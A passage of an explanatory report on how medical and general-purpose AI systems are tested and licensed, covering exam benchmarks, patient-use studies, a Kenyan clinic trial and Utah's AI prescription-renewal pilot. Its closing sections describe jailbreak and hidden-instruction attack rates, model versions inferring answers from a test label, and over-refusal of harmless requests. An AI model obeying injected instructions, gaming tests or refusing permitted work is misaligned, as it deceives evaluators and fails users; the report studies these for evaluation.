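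The wording of the instructions can also change the result. Lasik and colleagues found signs that when the instructions included a sample answer to show the format, models tended to choose that answer. The falls in score show that 90% on one version of an exam is poor evidence of what a model would score on another version of the same questions. They don't measure how far models are behind doctors, because doctors would probably lose marks on many of the altered questions too.

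### When patients ask the questions

A medical exam question usually gives a tidy summary of a patient's symptoms, history and test results, which somebody had to collect. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a 1975 study in which doctors' diagnoses based on the referral letter and the patient's own account matched the final diagnosis for 66 of 80 new patients. If taking the history contributes this much to diagnosis, a model that receives a finished summary has skipped a large part of the job.

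Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested how language models perform when ordinary people have to supply the information. The researchers, mostly at the University of Oxford, recruited 1,298 UK adults. Each participant read up to two of ten invented scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache, and imagined having the symptoms at home. They then chose one of five responses, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions that might be causing the symptoms.

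The researchers randomly assigned people to four groups. Three groups consulted a language model: GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The fourth used whatever they normally would, mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Each group gave 600 answers. Three doctors had agreed on the right response to each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

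Given the full text of the scenarios, the models alone named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time. The group without an assigned model did better, with 1.76 times the odds of success. If a third of the people using models succeeded, about 47% of the group without an assigned model did.

The models were less impressive at choosing the right response. On their own, they chose correctly 56.3% of the time, so they would have sent many patients to the wrong place even without any user confusion. People using the models chose correctly less than 44.2% of the time, about as often as the fourth group. The most striking gap Bean and colleagues found is therefore in naming conditions.

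In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, well below their results when given the full text. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 people left out important details in their first message, and only seven of those mentioned more symptoms later. The models also misled some people. When two users described very similar symptoms of a brain haemorrhage, the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

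Another large loss came after the model gave its advice. On average, a model suggested 2.2 conditions, about a third of which were correct, and users were hardly better than chance at picking the right ones. A doctor would normally say which possibility was most worrying and check that the patient had understood.

Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 MedQA questions about the same medical conditions. The models' scores had almost no correlation with how well people did with the models' help. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20%.

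They also had a language model play the patient in place of the human users. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, but their results did not show which scenarios people would find hard. The simulated patients may have described their symptoms more completely, or been better at picking out the important part of the reply.

The experiment has clear limits. Participants were not ill or frightened, and they earned £2.25 whatever they decided. The conversations took place between August and October 2024, so the models are more than two years old. Newer ones may ask better questions and explain their advice more clearly. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat with newer models and human users, so we don't know how much of the gap remains.

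Some newer evidence comes from tests without human users. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* cites an evaluation of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health service. In more than half of the emergencies tested, the system advised patients to seek care within 24 to 48 hours instead of sending them to an emergency department.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, point out that this figure represents 33 failures out of 64 cases, and that the 64 cases were variants of just four descriptions. Those four covered only a severe asthma attack and a dangerous complication of diabetes, so the result is closer to evidence about two conditions than to 64 independent trials. The researchers rewrote the cases as messages from patients, and argue that the exam-like format had itself affected the measured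 failure rate. An artificial test can make a model look worse than it is, as well as better.

### Ordering the tests

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) introduced SDBench, a Microsoft benchmark that tests whether an AI system can decide what information to collect. Each case begins with a short description of a patient. The system asks questions and orders tests, and receives only the findings it requests. Each test adds to an estimated bill. When the system is ready, it gives its final diagnosis. The benchmark penalises both guessing too early and ordering every available test.

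Microsoft's own system, MAI-DxO, makes a language model play a panel of doctors who propose diagnoses, challenge one another and choose the next test. In the 2025 version of the study, OpenAI's o3 model alone diagnosed 78.6% of cases correctly, with tests costing $7,850 on average. MAI-DxO reached 79.9% for $2,397, or 85.5% for $7,184. Organising the questioning this way therefore cut the cost of tests by more than two-thirds at similar accuracy.

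Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced the latest results in October, alongside a paper in *Science*. MAI-DxO was right on 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Doctors scored 22% without reference materials and 36% with textbooks and internet searches, according to Park's *"Better Than a Doctor"* (2026) on the Korean news site iNews24. On cases from American emergency departments, MAI-DxO scored 80% and the doctors 47%.

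These differences are large, and the task is much closer to medical practice than a multiple-choice exam is. But the doctors were generalists, and Park cites an objection from the technology site TechCrunch that hospitals give such difficult cases to specialists or teams. The journal's cases are also published, so some may have been in the model's training data. This is less worrying because the model scored similarly on emergency cases, and hospital records are less likely to be in the training data.

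The benchmark leaves out the difficulty that Bean and colleagues found. It supplies accurate findings on request, whereas a real patient may misunderstand the question, forget a symptom or play it down. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not show whether patients would do better. Microsoft has arranged a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston to test the system with real patients.

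### A trial in Kenyan clinics

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) measured how real patients fared when their clinicians used a language model. The trial ran in 16 clinics in and around Nairobi from April to July 2025. The researchers randomly gave 52 clinical officers a tool based on GPT-4o and left 51 without it. These officers, who have a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care, saw 9,691 patients during the trial.

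The tool read each officer's notes during the consultation and showed a green signal if it detected no problem, yellow for a minor problem and red for a critical one. The officer could accept or ignore its suggestions, which makes this a form of supervised practice.

Expert doctors reviewed 2,000 consultations. When officers had the tool, the odds of a better rating were about 1.7 times as high for diagnoses, notes and treatment plans alike. The officers could copy the tool's text into their notes, so part of the improvement may have been in the writing rather than the care.

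The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, such as returning with the same symptoms or needing emergency care. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose officers had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjusting for differences between officers and clinics, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the tool lowered the odds of failure by 23%, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase. The adjustment reversed the direction of the result, probably because the two groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. At one clinic, 329 of 353 patients saw an officer with the tool.

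The trial did not settle whether the tool prevents treatment failures. Agweyu and colleagues had designed it to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%. Detecting a fall to 1.5% would take more than 30,000 patients, by the usual sample-size formula and with their own allowance for patients who share an officer. Independent reviewers attributed none of the six deaths or 27 hospital admissions to the tool, but the trial was too small to rule out rare harms.

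The trial also measured how officers responded to advice, which no exam can do. In a sample of 1,000 outputs with red alerts, experts judged 92% to be safe and appropriate, or mostly so, and 4% to be at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. The officers followed the advice fully in only 20% of these cases and ignored it in 23%. The experts thought the officer's decision about whether to follow it was justified in 28%. A more knowledgeable model might therefore have changed little unless officers also became better at using its advice.

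### Are exams still worth setting?

The best argument for keeping exams is that they can reject weak systems with little effort, even if high scores prove little. A model that can't identify the warning signs of a brain haemorrhage should not be used to advise anyone with a headache, and an automatic test can reveal that failure before a patient is involved. But a pass mark designed for people no longer excludes many models, since all 14 in Nananukul and Kejriwal's study passed. Examiners could make the test more selective by writing new questions, keeping them secret, withholding the answer choices and raising the pass mark.

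Experiments with human participants can also be affordable. Paying the participants in the Oxford experiment cost less than £3,000, and collecting the data took about eight weeks. The researchers' time would have added to the cost, but the expense is still small for a company about to offer medical advice to the public. A sensible order would be to start with the exam and altered versions of it, then test whether the system asks for the right information in simulated cases, then have people try it with invented symptoms. A system that did well in all of these could then be used under supervision in a clinic, where researchers can measure whether patients recover.

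Developers still need to test a model with people even if it has worked elsewhere. GPT-4o was one of the models that failed to help the public in Oxford's experiment, but clinical officers in Kenya made better-rated diagnoses with a later version of it. Both the tasks and the users were different. A clinical officer knows which symptoms to record and can recognise some bad advice, while a worried person at home may do neither. A licence for such a model would need to specify who may use it as well as what it may do.

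## Licensing AI as a clinician, and Utah's prescribing pilots

Two groups of American health researchers have described how a licence for clinical AI might work. Utah has let a company's AI renew prescriptions under a temporary waiver of state law, and plans to have doctors check fewer of the AI's decisions as evidence builds up. The waiver works much like a licence, though the state does not call it one.

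### Two designs for a licence

Bressman, Shachar, Stern and Mehrotra published the more detailed design, *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in November 2025. They argue that the FDA's rules for medical software suit a tool that one manufacturer builds for a narrow task, such as classifying lung lesions. A generative model, by contrast, can interpret lab results, help with doses and answer patients' questions. One company may have built the model, another adapted it and others added plug-ins, so it is unclear who is responsible for the result. The table shortens the version Penn LDI published.

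| Part of the licence | Human clinician | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | Accredited degree, national exams, supervised training | Tests of defined competences, then a supervised "residency" at accredited centres |
| Scope of practice | Approved services, patients and degree of independence | The same, with guidance on how closely a clinician must supervise each function |
| Local permission | A hospital grants privileges and can suspend them | A hospital's AI committee approves each use, tracks quality and can switch the model off |
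| Continuing oversight | Further education and periodic tests | Updated tests every year and reports on clinical performance |
| Discipline | Fines, retraining, suspension or loss of licence | Probation, compulsory repairs, suspension or loss of licence, with a public record |
| Liability | Manufacturers, health systems and clinicians may all be liable | The supervising clinician and institution for closely supervised or riskier work; the developer as independence grows |

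Ideally, a new federal board would run the scheme. The FDA could still assess products before they go on sale, so developers would not have to apply to 50 states. State medical boards could handle complaints and discipline.

Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel proposed a simpler sequence in *JAMA* in April 2026. A system would have to score at or above the human median on all three US medical licensing exams. It would then practise under supervision before receiving a licence that covers one setting and expires after a set time.

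The exams would probably exclude few leading models, which pass such tests easily. The limits on the licence look more useful. GPT-4o helped clinical officers in Kenya but not members of the public in Oxford's experiment, so it makes sense to license a model for one setting at a time. An expiry date also forces a new review, which California's deployment permits for driverless cars do not.

Both designs therefore depend heavily on supervised practice. A human residency takes years, partly because people learn slowly and see one patient at a time. An AI residency could be much shorter, but a doctor would still have to check each decision. By the rule of three, it takes 3,000 decisions without a serious error to show that such errors occur less than once in 1,000. At five minutes per decision, that is 250 hours of a doctor's time, which a company could easily afford. Showing a rate below one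 in 100,000 would take 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of full-time work. Those hours would cover only one task, and general-purpose models are attractive because they can do many.

### Responsibility, expertise and the place of doctors

One objection is that discipline may not work on software. Fear of losing their licence, and with it their livelihood, encourages doctors to be careful. Software can't fear this, so a board has to threaten the developer's income instead. That could work well, since a company can repair every copy at once. But if thousands of clinics depend on a model, a board might hesitate to suspend it because doing so would disrupt patients' care. Probation and compulsory repairs would give the board milder options.

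Liability is harder to settle while a doctor supervises the AI. A doctor who checked 200 AI decisions in a day, at two minutes each, would spend nearly seven hours on them. Under Bressman and colleagues' design, the doctor and the institution could be liable for all 200. If the AI failed to ask about a symptom, the doctor might have no way of knowing. Making the developer liable would put the cost on the party best able to fix the fault, but the developer may blame the company that built the underlying model.

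It is also unclear who should examine these systems. Medical boards know what good care looks like, but most were not set up to test software. AI specialists can test software but lack the medical knowledge to judge care. A federal board could employ both kinds of expert, so that each state would not have to find its own.

Another question is whether AI should replace doctors at all. Some of what a doctor does in a routine appointment is hard to list in advance, such as noticing that a patient has lost weight. But many patients have no regular doctor to notice it, so a fair comparison is with the care they would otherwise get, which may be none. Doctors and developers both have a financial interest in the answer, so neither group should set the standard alone.

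### Has licensing improved human services?

The evidence that licensing improves the work of human professionals is mixed, which weakens the case for copying it for AI. A White House review, *Occupational Licensing* (2015), found that stricter licensing was associated with better quality in only two of the 12 studies it examined. *Consumer Protection in an Online World* (Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues, 2020) studied an online market for home repairs and improvements. It found that stricter licensing rules were associated with higher prices and less competition, but not with more satisfied customers.

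Studies of medical licensing have found both fewer deaths and higher prices. Anderson, Brown and colleagues (2020), in *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health*, compared American states and cities that began licensing midwives at different times between 1900 and 1940, and found that licensing reduced mothers' deaths by roughly 7%. Kleiner, Marier and colleagues (2016), in *Relaxing Occupational Licensing Requirements*, found that tighter limits on what nurse practitioners could do without a doctor raised the price of a child's check-up by 3% to 16%. They found no effect on infant deaths or the cost of malpractice insurance.

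A plausible explanation is that a licence helps most when some practitioners are dangerously bad and customers can't tell which. That was true of midwifery in 1900 and may be true of medical AI now. Extra restrictions on people who are already competent mostly raise prices. If this explanation is right, the value of an AI licence will depend on whether its tests can identify the bad systems.

### Utah's waiver for Doctronic

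Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024. The office can waive particular state rules for a limited time so a company can try a product under supervision, an arrangement often called a regulatory sandbox. In January 2026 it announced a 12-month agreement with Doctronic, which already offered video visits with doctors and health advice from a chatbot.

The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which is the signed version despite its title. Doctronic's AI may renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances, which are drugs under special legal limits because people may abuse them. The agreement lists 192 permitted drugs, including treatments for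 high blood pressure, diabetes and depression.

A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The system checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national database of prescription records. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, it passes the case to a doctor. Otherwise it asks the patient what the drug is for and whether it is working. It also asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in health. It then either approves the renewal or refers the patient to one of Doctronic's doctors. The pharmacist can see that the renewal came from an AI and can ask a doctor to review it. Patients pay $4, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*.

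Doctronic supported its application with a study of 500 urgent-care visits, in which its AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time. Deseret News (2026) reported the company's 99% figure when the pilot began. The study is weak evidence about the task that Utah approved, because people usually go to urgent care with a new problem. Renewing a blood-pressure drug raises different questions, such as whether the patient's kidneys still work well enough for the current dose.

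The state agreed not to enforce its rules on unlicensed practice against Doctronic for these renewals. It also agreed not to discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal the AI handled, if the doctor has no direct contact with the patient. Injured patients can still sue. Either side can end the agreement at any time, for any reason.

Many human licences are much harder to withdraw. But Doctronic's terms of service undermined the right to sue, as the state later discovered. They denied that the company could be liable for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (6 May 2026) proposed deleting the denial and lifting the cap for renewals. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary by Michelle Mello of Stanford, had already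 warned that the contract left Doctronic's accountability for injuries unclear.

### Three phases of review

The agreement reduces the doctors' role in steps.

| Phase | Patients | When a doctor reviews the AI's decision |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Before the prescription goes to the pharmacy, in every case |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Afterwards, in every case |
| Three | All later patients | Afterwards, in 5–10% of renewals each month |

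Published accounts of these phases differ. Dinsmore describes 250 renewals for each class of drug, followed by checks on about 10%. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* puts the 10% check in phase two. The signed agreement counts patients rather than renewals, sets no separate number for each class, and requires review of every decision in phase two. The office's director can amend the plan in writing, so the practice may have changed since.

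The difference matters because the agreement sorts the drugs into nine classes. Reviewing 250 renewals in each class would mean 2,250 checks before the AI could act alone, compared with 250 if one renewal were checked for each of 250 patients.

In each phase, Doctronic must measure how often the AI approves a request, how often doctors agree with it, and how often the prescription reaches the pharmacy. Later phases add how often patients and pharmacists ask for a doctor, and then patient satisfaction. But the phase rules set no pass mark for these measures. The state has said that the AI must show "consistent safety" before moving to the next phase, which leaves officials to decide what that means after seeing the results. In the IDx-DR trial, by contrast, the researchers set the pass mark beforehand.

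### The first five months

In May, the state published results from the first five months. Fierce Healthcare reported that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor. The table scales the results to 1,000 requests.

| What happened | Requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal, and the first doctor agreed | 655 |
| AI recommended renewal, the first doctor wanted more information, and a second doctor found the renewal appropriate | 43 |
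| AI recommended renewal, and neither doctor found it appropriate on the information available | 22 |
| AI passed the case to a doctor, who agreed that it should | 193 |
| AI passed the case to a doctor, who thought this overly cautious | 87 |

The AI can tell some difficult cases from easy ones. Doctors accepted 91% of the renewals it recommended, but thought only 31% of the cases it escalated could have been renewed without their review. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that it escalated cases for reasons such as complications or a need for new lab work.

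The most important figure for safety is how many difficult cases the AI missed. The first doctor to look at each request thought that 258 of the 1,000 needed more attention. The AI had escalated 193 of these, or three-quarters, and recommended renewal for the other 65. If we use the second doctor's view of those 65 instead, the AI missed 22 of 215 difficult cases, or 10%.

The most favourable result, that at least one doctor approved 97% of the recommended renewals, is less impressive than it sounds because a second doctor reviewed only the cases that the first had questioned. The second review could therefore only raise the approval rate. If an equally strict second doctor had reviewed all 720 renewals, that doctor would also have questioned 65, made up of the 22 that both questioned and 43 of the 655 that the first had accepted. Both doctors would then have approved 612, or 85%.

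We also don't know exactly how many requests the percentages represent. Fierce Healthcare called the sample small. Phase one was due to end after 250 patients, though some patients made more than one request. If there were 250 requests, doctors accepted about 164 of 180 recommended renewals, and the 95% confidence interval for the approval rate is about 86% to 94%.

The reviewing doctors worked for Doctronic, which may have given them a reason to be lenient. They also judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention dizziness and the AI did not ask, the doctor would see no sign of a problem and approve the renewal. An independent doctor who phoned a random sample of patients might find problems missing from the record.

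The state had reported earlier, after about three months, that it knew of no serious safety incidents. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, Doctronic rated its disagreements with doctors as carrying no risk, minor risk or minor-to-moderate risk. This is mildly reassuring, but doctors were checking every renewal before it reached a patient, so the absence of serious incidents is weak evidence of what the AI would do alone.

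### What 250 patients can show

Suppose the AI had got through phase one without a single serious error. By the rule of three, with one renewal per patient, the upper limit on its error rate would be

3 / 250 = 1.2%.

If the system then renewed 10,000 prescriptions a year, a clean record in phase one would be compatible with as many as 120 serious errors a year. A clean record through phase two as well would lower the limit to 3/1,250, or 0.24%, which is 24 errors a year. The phases can therefore expose a bad system, but they are too short to show that serious errors are very rare.

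The limit is also an average over all the drugs. Five of the 192 prevent blood clots, and a mistake with one of these can cause a dangerous bleed. If patients were spread evenly over the list, six or seven of the 250 would be taking one. Seven error-free renewals would still be consistent with an error rate as high as 35%. Under the rule that Dinsmore describes, 250 error-free renewals of these drugs would have lowered that limit to 1.2%.

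Phase three is better at detecting common faults than rare ones. Suppose the AI renews 1,000 prescriptions a month. If one in 20 is wrong, a doctor who checks 5% of the renewals has a 92% chance of seeing at least one mistake each month. If one in 500 is wrong, there are two mistakes a month, and even a 10% sample has only a 19% chance of including at least one. The plan also includes quarterly reviews of escalated cases, but these reviews would not reveal a dangerous case that the AI had wrongly approved.

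The count starts again if the AI changes. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more requests after seeing how many escalations were needless. But 193 of every 280 escalations were justified. If the adjusted system approved 100 of those 280 requests without getting better at telling justified escalations from needless ones, about 69 of the 100 would be cases that a doctor should have seen. State officials seem aware of this risk. TechTarget quotes them as welcoming caution in a new system and saying of a reduction in escalations, "we aren't rushing to see that happen".

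These calculations do not cover deliberate misuse. An outside security team tested the system by attacking it and found potential vulnerabilities. The state replied that safeguards make harm to typical users unlikely and that fixed blocks prevent the release of controlled substances. This reply addresses accidents better than attacks, because attackers are not typical users. They can try many approaches and repeat the one that works, so a low average error rate offers little protection against them.

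### The medical board's objection

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) urged the state to suspend the pilot immediately, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. They said that the board had learned of the agreement only after the system went live, and that each renewal requires a clinician to reconsider the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works. The board's chair, Alan Smith, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that patients' health has often changed by the time they return after six months. He was particularly worried about blood thinners.

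The state refused the next day. In the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials replied that a doctor was still approving every renewal, that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch, and that the board's role was advisory. They invited the board to help examine the data and vet future pilots.

The review of every renewal was a good reason not to stop phase one, but it did not address the board's concern that in later phases a patient might receive a drug before a doctor had looked at the case. The state had also left out the body that disciplines doctors, and ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported in July that the five people overseeing the programme were AI specialists and that none was a doctor. The state and the board have since formed a joint working group.

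Much of the disagreement is about information the AI lacks. Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has collected, but not recent blood tests, blood pressure or a doctor's notes. A doctor may have stopped a drug at the last visit while the old prescription still looks active in the database. In its May memorandum, the state's AI office considered making Doctronic obtain the patient's full medical record or offer a free video visit. It decided that the company should recommend both options, but that patients could decline them and still get a renewal.

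The office argued that ordinary renewals often rest on no more information than Doctronic has. A doctor covering for a colleague may approve a queue of requests with little review. Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill without the prescriber's approval, for 30 days or the amount last dispensed. A strict rule might also exclude the people the pilot could help most, since about 22% of Utah adults have no primary-care provider.

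These are fair points, but the office conceded that the comparison is imperfect. A pharmacist may know the patient, and an emergency doctor can examine them. Past test results also matter most in long-term treatment. The office played down the risk of not having them because the list already excluded drugs that require routine laboratory monitoring. Yet the same memorandum proposed that patients taking any of three blood thinners, or the blood-pressure drug chlorthalidone, should have laboratory results on file. If those results are necessary, the original list was less cautious than the office had assumed.

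The proposed changes would narrow the AI's scope of practice. Flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, would come off the list. Before each refill of the three blood thinners, the AI would have to ask about signs of bleeding, other medicines and planned operations, and send any patient who answered yes to a doctor. The first supply would last 30 days, and the patient would have to see a doctor after about 90 days. By July the state had removed a drug for irregular heartbeats and several others, the Inquirer reported. The board's criticism seems to have made the pilot safer, even though the state refused to suspend it.

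Delay has risks too. The office cites an estimate that about 125,000 Americans die each year because they do not take their medicines as prescribed. Doctronic's other co-founder, Matt Pavelle, attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription. An easy renewal could save the life of someone who would otherwise run out of pills. But a patient who would have seen a doctor anyway gains convenience and loses a check-up. The state did not yet have good evidence on how many patients of each kind were using the service.

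### Benchmarks and federal law

Like the licence that Bressman and colleagues proposed, Utah's pilot limits the AI to stated tasks, puts it under supervision and allows the state to withdraw permission. But it lacks common entry standards, and in its first months it had no examiners independent of the company. In April, Bressman criticised the pilot as part of a wider pattern in which companies choose their own benchmarks, persuade regulators to accept them, and promise to study performance after deployment. Bressman wants a central body to define the necessary competences and test for risks such as invented facts before patients are involved, but does not oppose AI prescribing.

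Utah could reply that no such body exists, and that a small trial with doctors checking everything is a reasonable way to learn what its standards should be. This argument is persuasive for phase one, which closely resembles the residency in Bressman and colleagues' design. It is less persuasive for the move to phase two, because the agreement sets no result that would prevent that move.

The legal position is also unsettled. States regulate the practice of medicine, while the FDA regulates medical devices. Utah and Doctronic treat prescribing as medical practice. Bressman argues that software that prescribes is a device under the FDA's guidance. He also notes that the agency had not authorised any generative model as of April. A bill in Congress would allow an AI to prescribe with a state's approval, which suggests federal law does not clearly allow it now.

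A state can waive its own rules but not federal ones. The FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). That lets the pilot continue, but it does not mean the FDA has found the system safe, and a later administration could decide to intervene.

### New pilots and outside evaluators

In August, Doctronic was still in phase one, but Utah had approved more companies. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) listed pilots by Legion Health, Nolla Health and August AI alongside Doctronic's. August AI will renew routine prescriptions, and another company, Expect Fitness, will design exercise and care plans for women who need pelvic floor therapy. Neither pilot had begun by early October, according to *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026).

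In Nolla's pilot, unlike Doctronic's, the AI writes first-time prescriptions. Adults with acne send photographs of their face and answer questions, and the system chooses a cream or other topical treatment. It does not prescribe pills or treat severe acne. The service starts at $4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*).

A doctor approves each prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the AI prescribes by itself and a doctor reviews its decisions daily. After that, doctors review a sample every week. The pilot ends on 5 October 2027.

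A first prescription is harder to judge than a renewal. When Doctronic's AI renews a drug, a human clinician has already diagnosed the patient and chosen the treatment, whereas Nolla's AI has to decide whether the patient has acne. But a wrong cream will usually do less harm than a wrong heart drug. Nolla's AI can also choose only from treatment plans approved in advance, so experts can examine every plan it might offer. They would still need to test whether it chooses the right one for each patient.

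The upper limit on the error rate would be 3% if there were no serious errors among the first 100 patients, and 0.5% if there were none among all 600. Nolla says that clinicians have agreed with more than 96% of its AI's recommendations in real cases. At that rate, doctors might disagree with three or four of the first 100. To use the trial as a test, the state needs to decide beforehand which disagreements count as failures and how many it will accept.

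The state seems to have learned from the Doctronic dispute. Nolla worked with the medical board before launch, and practising doctors and dermatologists reviewed the design. Stevens (2026) reported in October that the state was also bringing in outside evaluators, in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*. The state signed contracts with University of Utah Health, Intermountain Health and others to test tools and report back, according to Utah News Dispatch's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026).

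Outside evaluators could fix the most obvious weakness in Doctronic's results. They could have independent doctors judge a random sample of requests, both those the AI approved and those it escalated, without seeing its decisions. They could also follow patients for several months to see who stopped taking their medicine, had side effects or went to hospital. Large health systems have the records and staff to do this, though they may have an interest in cheaper care or in resisting a competitor.

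Utah is now considering permanent rules. On 24 November the state's AI office published a draft law that divides clinical AI into three classes, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026). An "assistive" system can suggest a diagnosis but takes no clinical action until a licensed provider decides. A "directive" system must follow an approved protocol but acts before a provider reviews the case. An "integrated autonomous" system can diagnose, treat or prescribe without what would count as meaningful review under the draft.

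A review counts as meaningful only if a licensed provider evaluates the particular output for the particular patient before the patient receives it. Doctronic's phase one would meet that test if the doctors looked properly at each case. The checks in phases two and three would not, because they happen after the AI has issued the prescription. The draft would also make the company legally responsible as a provider, with no protection from malpractice claims. Doctronic's terms of service had tried to avoid that responsibility. The office describes the text as "not set in stone" and has asked for comments before the legislature's 2027 session.

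## Testing general-purpose models before release

Doctronic's AI could do only one thing, so Utah could count how often doctors agreed with it. A general-purpose model has no fixed set of tasks. Customers use the same model to write software, fill in tax forms and plan experiments, and they find new uses after its release. Examiners therefore have no complete list of tasks from which to draw a fair sample.

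Developers therefore test mainly for particular dangers. They check whether the model could help somebody do serious harm, whether its safeguards would prevent that, and whether it does harmful things that nobody asked for. In the first kind of test, a high score is a reason for caution rather than approval. If a model is very good at breaking into computers, for example, its developer has to restrict it.

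### Who decides at each step

A system card is a report that a developer publishes with a new model, describing the model's tests and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers a model the company released in September 2026.

| Step | Who does the work | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Use inside the company | OpenAI runs behaviour tests that can block internal use, then restricts use for an initial period | OpenAI |
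| Ability tests | OpenAI and outside evaluators | OpenAI decides which danger threshold the model has reached |
| Misuse and behaviour tests | OpenAI, private security firms, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) | OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation on the safeguards, and its leadership decides |
| Limited release | Selected organisations use the model | OpenAI chooses them |
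| General release | Paying customers and software developers use the model | OpenAI |

The outside evaluators supply evidence, but OpenAI makes every decision in the table. Test results can still slow a release. In August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" hacking abilities, and it expanded its testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

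### Ability tests

OpenAI sets two danger thresholds, High and Critical, for abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI research. A model can reach Critical in cybersecurity by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

Astra got full marks on ExploitBench, a test built from 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in a browser. OpenAI warned that this score might be inflated. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different old flaw, and used that one instead. OpenAI therefore added a test that used only flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended.

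OpenAI's experts also had Astra attack a real browser in a laboratory, supervising it but giving no hints. It found a way in after 29 hours. The experts then realised that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack to the official version, which took another 12 hours. OpenAI concluded that the model had reached the Critical threshold.

The security firm Irregular found a similar jump in ability but a clearer limit. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges, compared with 34 for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but the firm saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The two examiners may just define "hardened" differently. A legal threshold would need a definition that both could apply.

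Low scores are harder to interpret, because a model may know an answer and refuse to give it. On a 60-question biology test, Astra scored 63%, or 90% if OpenAI counted every refusal as correct. The experts' benchmark was 80%, so whether Astra beat it depended on how OpenAI counted refusals. For its most sensitive biology tests, OpenAI uses a version of the model that it has not trained to refuse.

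A model can also use clues in the test itself. OpenAI stopped using one biology test partly because some unfinished versions of the model had used a label in the testing software to infer how many answers were correct.

Evaluators keep finding new abilities in models after release. On 1 December, AISI, a British government body, published results from its hardest simulated company network so far, in which nobody had deliberately planted a weakness. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) links to its announcement that both models had solved this network. By then, GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for almost three months.

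### Misuse tests

A jailbreak is a message designed to make a model give help that its developer trained it to refuse. OpenAI tried a fixed set of jailbreaks on Astra, half of them written by an attacking program that OpenAI had not used in training. Astra refused 91.5% of the hacking requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison favours Astra, because OpenAI had chosen messages that worked on earlier models.

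Attackers can also try more than once. The security firm Gray Swan hid malicious instructions in material that a model would read while working, such as web pages. Within 15 attempts per scenario, an attack on Astra succeeded 8.5% of the time, down from 27% for Sol. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be only about 0.6%, since

1 − 0.994¹⁵ ≈ 0.086.

Astra would therefore have scored above 99% on a test that allowed one attempt. A useful certificate would include the number of attempts the examiners made.

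Stronger safeguards can make a model refuse more harmless requests. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, found that Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse, up from 66.2% for Sol. But it also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%.

### Behaviour tests

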